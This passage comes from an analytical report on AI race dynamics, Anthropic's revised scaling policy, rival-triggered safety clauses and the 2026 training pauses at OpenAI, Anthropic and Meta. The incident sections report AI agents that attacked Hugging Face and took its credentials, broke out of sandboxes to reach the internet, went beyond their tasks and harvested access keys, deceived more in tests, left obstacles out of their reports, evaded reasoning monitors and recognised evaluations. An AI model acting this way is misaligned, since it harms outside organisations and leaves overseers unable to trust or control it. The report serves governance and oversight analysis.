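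Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. When ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own. They also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement. The model is therefore a weak argument against disclosure laws, although publishing test results does show a developer's rivals how close they are.

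The model leaves out most of this topic, including boards, customers and regulators. Its teams race once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release several AI models a year and can cause harm well before anyone has won, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The model also assumes that cutting precautions makes a team faster. It explains why sensible teams might behave recklessly, but its percentages are not estimates of any real risk.

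*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that competition encourages unsafe choices. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race against an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants didn't need a board's consent, though, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation to develop unsafely than of what a company would do.

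### How much does the contest matter?

Larkfield would lose ground to its rival if it held back, and if it went ahead it would bear only $4 billion of the $40 billion that the extra risk costs society. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure these two incentives separately. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable.

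In the main scenario, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Removing the contest for the prize would close more than 90% of that gap, even if each developer still ignored most of the harm to others. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the harm to others is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%, or 44% in a milder scenario that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

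Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads developers to spend that much. The split between the two causes is more informative than the totals, but both change with the scenario.

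One common proposal is to make every developer spend more of its compute on safety. In the model, raising that share from the scenario's 5% to 25% would still leave a 53.6% chance of catastrophe, because each developer would gain as much as before by speeding up. Another common proposal is for one developer to slow down on its own. If it slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, so the industry would get only part of the benefit.

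Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research at once. This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two papers study different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is close behind makes a leader nervous, but a leader whose rival already has all of its discoveries has no lead to protect. In practice, developers publish late and withhold a lot, and anything they publish also reaches developers abroad.

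### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. But Williams and Freund explain that a footnote let the company depart from this commitment in some circumstances. In the 2023 version, the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to apply whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

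In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the general commitment is gone. An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay a model:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
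- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their safeguards.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all develop highly capable models in the same month. One competitor has excellent safeguards and the other has almost none. Neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. A promise to wait would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in a close race like this, with a reckless competitor.

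The commitments are also weak when the evidence is poor. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and would then have to use its judgement. The threshold for a highly capable model is high. Under the July 2026 version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of AI. Anthropic now adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

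According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if its competitors were careless, but now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if its competitors are careful or it is well ahead. It kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so with no more effort or expense than the competitor, though this promise does not oblige it to delay a model.

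### Who approved the change, and why?

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could advise on the rewrite but not veto it. According to AI Coachella Valley (2026), a second-hand account of a report in TIME, chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the rewrite unanimously. If so, the change did not override any director.

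Anthropic mainly argues that risk depends on the whole industry. It says that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

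Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague. By 2025 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that it was high either. Governments had done less than the company hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need might also be impossible for one company. For instance, it cited the research organisation RAND's view that full protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

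Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models so much that the effect would be similar. He did not think such a pause would be good for Anthropic "on the merits".

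According to Karnofsky, the old rule had a fair chance of stopping the company within two years. The company changed the rule before it was holding up any model.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic drew criticism in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the rule that it would stop if it lacked them. This commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on that rule. Others pointed to the money that Amodei and his colleagues stood to make from the company's stock market listing.

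Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always included a way out. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a stronger impression. He also asked who had promised what to whom, because he had seen few specific examples.

The text of the policy supports Karnofsky, since the footnote showed that the promise had conditions. But the critics are right that the rewrite removed something of value. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke an escape clause, and it had promised to press the US government to act if it did so. METR, the evaluation group that developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, had recommended in 2023 that a company using such a clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Much of the deterrent was the embarrassment of making such an announcement.

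Some oversight remains. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors' models are already dangerous, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report, describe what it has done to warn the public and regulators, and get approval from the board and the trust.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the footnote, which would have given it a reason to play down the danger its own models added. Williams and Freund decided that an honest weak rule was better than a strict one the company would not follow. Their main worry is that other developers will copy the weaker promise without copying the Risk Reports.

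### Clauses that a rival can trigger

Other developers' frameworks also let them loosen their rules in response to competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework does this less explicitly. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model becomes easier to release once a competitor has released an equally dangerous one.

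| Developer and version | What a rival does | What the developer may then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | Passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Catches up | Stop delaying its model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements |
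| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Does not adopt similar protocols | Reconsider adopting its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Makes the same dangerous ability available | Treat its own model as less of an added risk |

OpenAI's clause had the strictest conditions. Before using it, OpenAI had to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so these conditions may change. They are worth keeping because a public acknowledgement lets outsiders challenge the adjustment.

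These clauses make sense for each company alone. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, withholding a similar model protects hardly anyone. Together, however, the clauses let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. One release without safeguards could lead several companies to loosen their rules, and each could truthfully say it had not gone first.

The company that wants to release a model also decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, although it usually knows little about them and has a financial interest in the answer. An outside body could make that judgement, but none of these clauses requires this.

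### Is competition the real reason?

Competition can also make developers more careful. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first. Karnofsky believes that, because of the policy, Anthropic made its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons than it otherwise would have. The company found those safeguards manageable, but dropped its promise when it foresaw needing safeguards that would have stopped it for years. This fits the Larkfield example, in which the company waits if the delay doesn't set it back too much.

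Customers may also punish carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers who share a market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer may be found out and earn nothing. If cutting corners doubles a developer's speed, it gets two-thirds of the market against a safe rival, instead of half. Leaving aside the final prize and the cost of precautions, cutting corners then pays only if the chance of being found out is below 25%. Audits and incident reports raise that chance, as well as informing regulators.

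A lead may also be worth less than developers claim. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a poor third quarter in 2026 compared with OpenAI and others, partly because its models had slipped in practical quality. Its revenue still grew by about 45% in three months, and investors valued it at $1.5 trillion in November, even though the government had taken its best models offline for 18 days in June. A company in that position could probably survive a safety delay of a few weeks.

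A developer might not survive a two-year pause. A lead could also become much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's main scenario, developers need about 15 months to cover the first half of the takeoff and only three for the second. A three-month delay near the end could decide the race, whereas a developer that delayed that long now might lose a few customers.

The race can also be an excuse, because a company can nearly always point to a less careful rival close behind, and outsiders can rarely check the claim. Even within Anthropic, people explained the rewrite differently. The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which each company would act differently if it could rely on the others. Karnofsky wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws.

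If a company says competition forces it to go ahead, one test of its sincerity is how hard it pushes for rules that would also bind its competitors. Larkfield would gain $4 billion from such a rule, so if it opposed the rule, competition would not be its real reason for going ahead. Williams and Freund applied this test to Anthropic in early 2026 and found that the company was pushing for such rules, but less than its own argument called for.

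Anthropic's claim that pausing while its rivals continue could make the world less safe is also open to dispute. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint reduces the risk somewhat because its rivals slow down a little. But Gan assumes that all developers are equally careful, while Anthropic assumes that less careful companies would take its place. Gan also notes that rivals' reactions depend on how the prize is divided. The answer therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would overtake it, which nobody has measured independently.

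### Slowing down together

If waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage only because its rivals don't wait, the obvious answer is for everyone to wait. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

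Both companies thus accepted on their own the part of the plan that slows them down only a little. Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will host the evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry does. This fits the Larkfield example, in which waiting alone loses $6 billion. It also means that no slowdown happens until somebody organises an agreement.

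Gan points out that the White House Accord, which both companies signed that month, sets no limit on how fast the signatories develop. In the model, the Accord could make each developer somewhat safer without slowing the race, because each would still gain as much from speeding up.

Competition law makes a private agreement between developers risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. If Larkfield and its rival agreed to hold back their models for six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would lose business to the other. A prosecutor could therefore describe the agreement as a cartel.

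An intention to protect the public is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

The law allows other kinds of cooperation. Companies can generally lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and courts are more tolerant of shared safety standards than of limits on output. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits like those over alleged coordination to slow AI. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors avoids some of the legal risk because the company published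 it as its own policy without negotiating it with anyone. But the promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful.

Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a private agreement among developers to limit the pace of development, but it is a poor reason not to ask Congress for a rule. A legal limit would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement.

An American law would not bind developers in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Secrecy makes an agreement harder to check, and a developer that can't tell whether its rival has slowed down has the same reason as Larkfield to go ahead.

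## When has oversight stopped or slowed a developer?

AI developers delayed some work in 2026 despite competition. Between July and October, OpenAI paused training twice, slowed its Astra model before release and cancelled the release of the next version. Anthropic and Meta also held work back. Most of what outsiders know about such delays comes from OpenAI, because it published far more dates and reasons than the other two.

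A delay is evidence of oversight only if an overseer's refusal caused it. If managers chose to stop and later restarted without asking anyone, the delay shows that they were cautious at the time. They could decide differently under more pressure.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Over a weekend, the agents took some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied private code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to law enforcement. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but had not understood what it meant. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on the tests involved.

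After learning of the attack, OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed this work case by case to decide what could safely resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

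OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so the public had no chance to ask whether it was ending too soon. Smaller training runs, tests, other research and product work continued during the pause, according to Fortune (2026). In its newsletter, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

OpenAI required stronger isolation, wider monitoring and better evidence of aligned behaviour before going further. Under a new rule, if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise they "are expected to pause the activity". This makes stopping the default, which is an improvement on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. But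 employees still make the decision, and OpenAI does not mention any duty to tell a director.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began when OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it lasted just over five weeks. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI says it "incurred great cost" but has not given a figure. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding idle chips and delayed models. The new monitoring adds a lasting overhead of roughly 20%, but only to the compute that OpenAI monitors for inference (running a model, as opposed to updating it). A training run that used half its compute for inference would therefore need about 10% more compute in total.

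### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the slowdown could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

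OpenAI had already spent heavily on the model. It built Astra with its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). After the warning, OpenAI continued some training and testing on systems that met stricter security rules, and delayed a significant amount until it had moved that work to such systems.

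On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it launched Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. The launch came 27 days after the company first said it would slow down. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand.

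The company gave evidence for its judgement:

- In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model involved in the July attack, refused 59%.
- In tests based on that attack, Sol tried to get into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and marked the tests itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The 91.5% also means that the model on its own failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI added further filters and monitoring.

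OpenAI restricted only part of the model. It first gave a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders planned for later. Amelia Glaese, the vice president who oversees OpenAI's safety work, warned that the extra checks might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work" (Business Standard, *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*).

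The Trump administration also reviewed Astra before its release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review productive and said OpenAI "of course" took part, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The review was voluntary, so officials could not have used it to make OpenAI delay the release.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the run for future versions of Astra, four days before it published its conclusion about Astra itself. Its framework still contained no safeguards for critical models. The run was subject to new security requirements, but OpenAI had written them during the hold and decided for itself that it had met them.

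### Eleven days in September

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The model had contacted a public chatbot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This was much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, but it came amid other bad news. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that OpenAI's agents had recently gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. They had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

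This pause was shorter than August's but broader in that it covered internal inference of the frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. It therefore interrupted internal deployment too. OpenAI's wording implies that customers kept access to models already on sale.

To decide whether it could restart training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

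"Trivially" is an important qualification because it leaves room for routes that take more effort. Some standard of this kind is reasonable, since perfect containment may be impossible. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the test and announced the result on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

A day before that announcement, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review showed that outsiders could find weaknesses in the monitoring on which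 OpenAI's decision depended, though it didn't show that restarting on 1 October was unsafe.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

While training was still paused, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new version was more persistent on hard tasks but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that internal tests also found more deception than in the earlier model.

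The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. Asianet Newsable reported that it fell on the eve of the company's annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched a new model. OpenAI was also under legal pressure from Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had sued the company in June and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks.

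OpenAI cancelled a release but kept most of the investment, because it planned to train the base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new models' prices with that of GPT-6.1 Sol, so this smaller related model did go on sale.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation and one day after California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra critical for hacking and high for biological and chemical dangers. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to customers with a high rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

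GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting such results plainly, but did not expect its precautions to be enough "if it mattered most".

GPT-6.1 Astra had failed at reporting honestly to users, among other things. OpenAI may have found the new model's omissions much milder, decided that closer monitoring made up for them, or lowered its standard. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has not published how much of this behaviour it accepts.

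It is also unclear who approved GPT-6.2. In the risk ratings that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes "we determined", without naming a person or committee. The ratings establish which safeguards the model needed, but somebody still had to decide that those safeguards were good enough.

### Anthropic and Meta

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, so a developer can switch off the riskiest ones and keep training in the rest.

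Anthropic had reason to be careful. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being accidentally left in environments that were not sealed off. It is unclear who at Anthropic ordered the pause, whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust knew about it in advance, or what it cost.

Even less is known about Meta's delay. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so the delay served as an example of a company managing its own risks. Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, so no overseer there could have held the model back for long if he had wanted to release it.

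| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer pause | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | The attack and Astra's test results | The whole run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | Test results | Parts of training, testing and release | Work on more secure systems | Released after 27 days, with limits |
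| OpenAI, September pause | Agent reached the internet | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use | Apparently, service to customers | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results | Release | Plans for further training of the base model | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 followed about seven weeks later |
| Anthropic | Not clear | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other work | Several weeks |
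| Meta's Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Release | Not known | Not known |

### Whose decisions were they?

The public explanations of these decisions came from managers, such as Glaese and Jain at OpenAI and Zuckerberg at Meta. In its two long posts about the summer's delays, OpenAI writes "we" throughout and mentions neither the Safety and Security Committee nor a board.

The committee normally works in private, so it may still have been involved. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice requested a delay, but he testified before any of the cases in the table happened. The only sworn evidence that the committee has used its power therefore concerns earlier models. The committee also oversees the investigation of the July attack, but finding out what went wrong is separate from deciding when training may resume.

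OpenAI could easily show whether any of the 2026 decisions came from the committee by listing the dates when the committee intervened and the models affected. Its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and the first was due roughly a year after its October 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked the company to include when and how the committee had required safeguards or delayed a model, and what the committee had known about the incidents before July.

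Under OpenAI's general policy, the company, not an overseer, decides whether a risk is unacceptable and how to respond. In September, OpenAI promised to respond appropriately whenever it finds such a risk, including by slowing or stopping work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard".

### Did review work, or did management choose to stop?

A supporter of internal review could point to Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI slowed Astra before the model was known to have harmed anyone, because it could not rule out a danger. This required less proof than showing that the danger existed. OpenAI then gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of its conference because of what its testers had found. A company that only pretended to review its models would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a few extra warnings.

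Both training pauses came after agents had already got out. The best evidence against relying on internal review is that OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, and testing continued. But as far as anyone outside knows, management did not overrule a reviewer who wanted to stop. The responders misjudged the evidence they had, and might have judged better if the monitors had been running.

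It isn't very reassuring that review works when the evidence is strong, because whoever decides how closely to monitor a model also decides how strong the evidence will be. Before July, OpenAI had chosen not to monitor every test in which a model used tools. The expanded monitoring may be the most useful outcome of the summer, because it gives reviewers evidence to act on before an outside company reports a break-in.

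The attack may also have influenced OpenAI's decisions about Astra. Seventeen days after disclosing what had happened at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while training was paused over another escape. Officials, journalists and customers were watching closely. The framework required OpenAI to act on Astra's results, and OpenAI might have acted just as carefully in a quiet year, but there was no quiet period in 2026 to compare with.

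The delays cost little compared with what developers have committed to spend. Larkfield, the imaginary developer that pays $150 million a month for its data centre, would pay about $55 million during an 11-day pause, $70 million during a two-week pause and $190 million during a 38-day hold. Even the longest would cost less than 2% of its $10 billion contract, and Larkfield could use the chips for something else in the meantime. Managers can afford to be careful when a delay costs so little, but nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if a reviewer had asked for a six-month delay.

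Judging by the public evidence, OpenAI's managers do act on bad test results, sometimes before any harm has occurred. But that evidence includes no case from these months in which an overseer inside one of the companies refused something management wanted and prevailed. In the clearest 2026 example of a developer being stopped against its wishes, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline.

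An overseer could have made the most difference at the restarts. An escape or a bad test result puts pressure on a company to stop, but after a few weeks competitors and unused chips put pressure on it to restart. If restarts had required an approval body's consent, that body would have had one decision to make on 28 August and another by 1 October. There is no public sign that anyone outside OpenAI's management made either decision.

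## What do overrides do to legitimacy and control?

Legitimacy is a recognised right to decide for the people a decision affects. Control is the practical ability to stop or reverse a decision. The two often go together, but a person or body can have one without the other.

California's attorney general has a good deal of legitimacy, because voters elected him to enforce the law, but little control. He cannot forbid a training run in advance, and he sued OpenAI only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. SpaceXAI has a good deal of control over Anthropic because it can cancel their compute contract on 90 days' notice, which could slow Anthropic down whatever its directors or trustees wanted. But SpaceXAI has little legitimacy in that role, since nobody chose it to decide how fast a competitor should scale up.

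Overseers also lose control of a model once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can keep a copy and a later objection cannot undo the release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### People who bear the risk have no vote

In the race between the imaginary developer Larkfield and its rival, an accident would cost society $2 trillion, of which Larkfield would bear $200 billion. The other 90% would fall on people who may own no shares, have no say over the directors and have never used the model.

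People often accept risks that others impose on them. An airline endangers everyone under its flight path, but elected legislatures made the rules for airlines, and a public regulator can ground a plane. No authority in the EU or the United States has a general power to refuse a dangerous AI training run. People outside an AI company therefore depend on overseers inside it, such as directors with a duty to the mission or trustees with no shares. If managers or investors override these overseers, the public loses its substitute for a vote and gets nothing in return.

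Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats at OpenAI in 2023, had joined the board hoping that the company's structure could be a model for other developers. In May 2024, they wrote in The Economist that they had come to believe that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and called on governments to regulate.

Toner and McCauley were on the losing side of the dispute, and one company's failure doesn't prove that every structure will fail. But OpenAI's board had unusually strong legal protection, because investors could not vote out any of its directors, and it still gave way in less than five days. So weaker protections against shareholders at other companies deserve some suspicion.

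### Why mission-driven companies drift

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, drew five lessons from the same events. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that unusual governance structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives".

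Tallarita borrowed the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* describes it as the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure. Hart and Zingales showed how this can happen even if most shareholders care about the mission.

Suppose a careful company has a million shareholders, each with $1,000 of shares. A buyer who plans to drop the company's precautions offers each of them $1,200. Every shareholder would give up $300 to keep the precautions, so they would all prefer the company to stay as it is. But one shareholder's refusal would not stop the sale, so each of them sells to gain the $200.

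Directors of an ordinary company may feel obliged to accept such an offer. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by turning down such a high price, even if they had thought Musk unfit to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse.

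A hostile buyer could not easily take over Anthropic or OpenAI, so drift would have to come from elsewhere. At OpenAI in 2023, it came from employees and suppliers. An employee deciding whether to sign the letter demanding Altman's return was in much the same position as a shareholder facing a hostile bid. Her refusal alone would not have saved the board, and she could have lost a great deal by refusing.

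When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to let an independent ethics board supervise the laboratory's work on artificial general intelligence, according to ProMarket. Google never publicly named the board's members. Outsiders could not tell whether the board had refused anything, so its existence gave them little reason to accept Google's decisions.

### Does an unelected board deserve to win?

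The public did not elect OpenAI's directors either. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas argued that legitimacy depends on accountability, and found it alarming that four people could decide so much with only the vaguest explanation. They wanted corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests. On this view, the public lost a check on OpenAI in the November 2023 override, but that check was a poor substitute for a vote.

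Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calling the selection of its trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The trustees now choose their own successors, which protects them from investors but gives the public no way to replace them.

Even an imperfect overseer can be better than none, because a trustee who owns no shares has less reason to play down a danger than an executive whose fortune depends on the release. Overriding the trustee moves the decision to someone with a larger conflict of interest and no better mandate. This argument is weaker if the overseer has behaved badly or refuses to give reasons. In that case, replacing the overseer after an independent review and publishing the findings could make the company's decisions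 more legitimate.

The letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return showed, at most, that he had the consent of the people he managed. Their support carries some weight because they knew the company far better than the public did, but they had no mandate to accept risks on behalf of people outside OpenAI.

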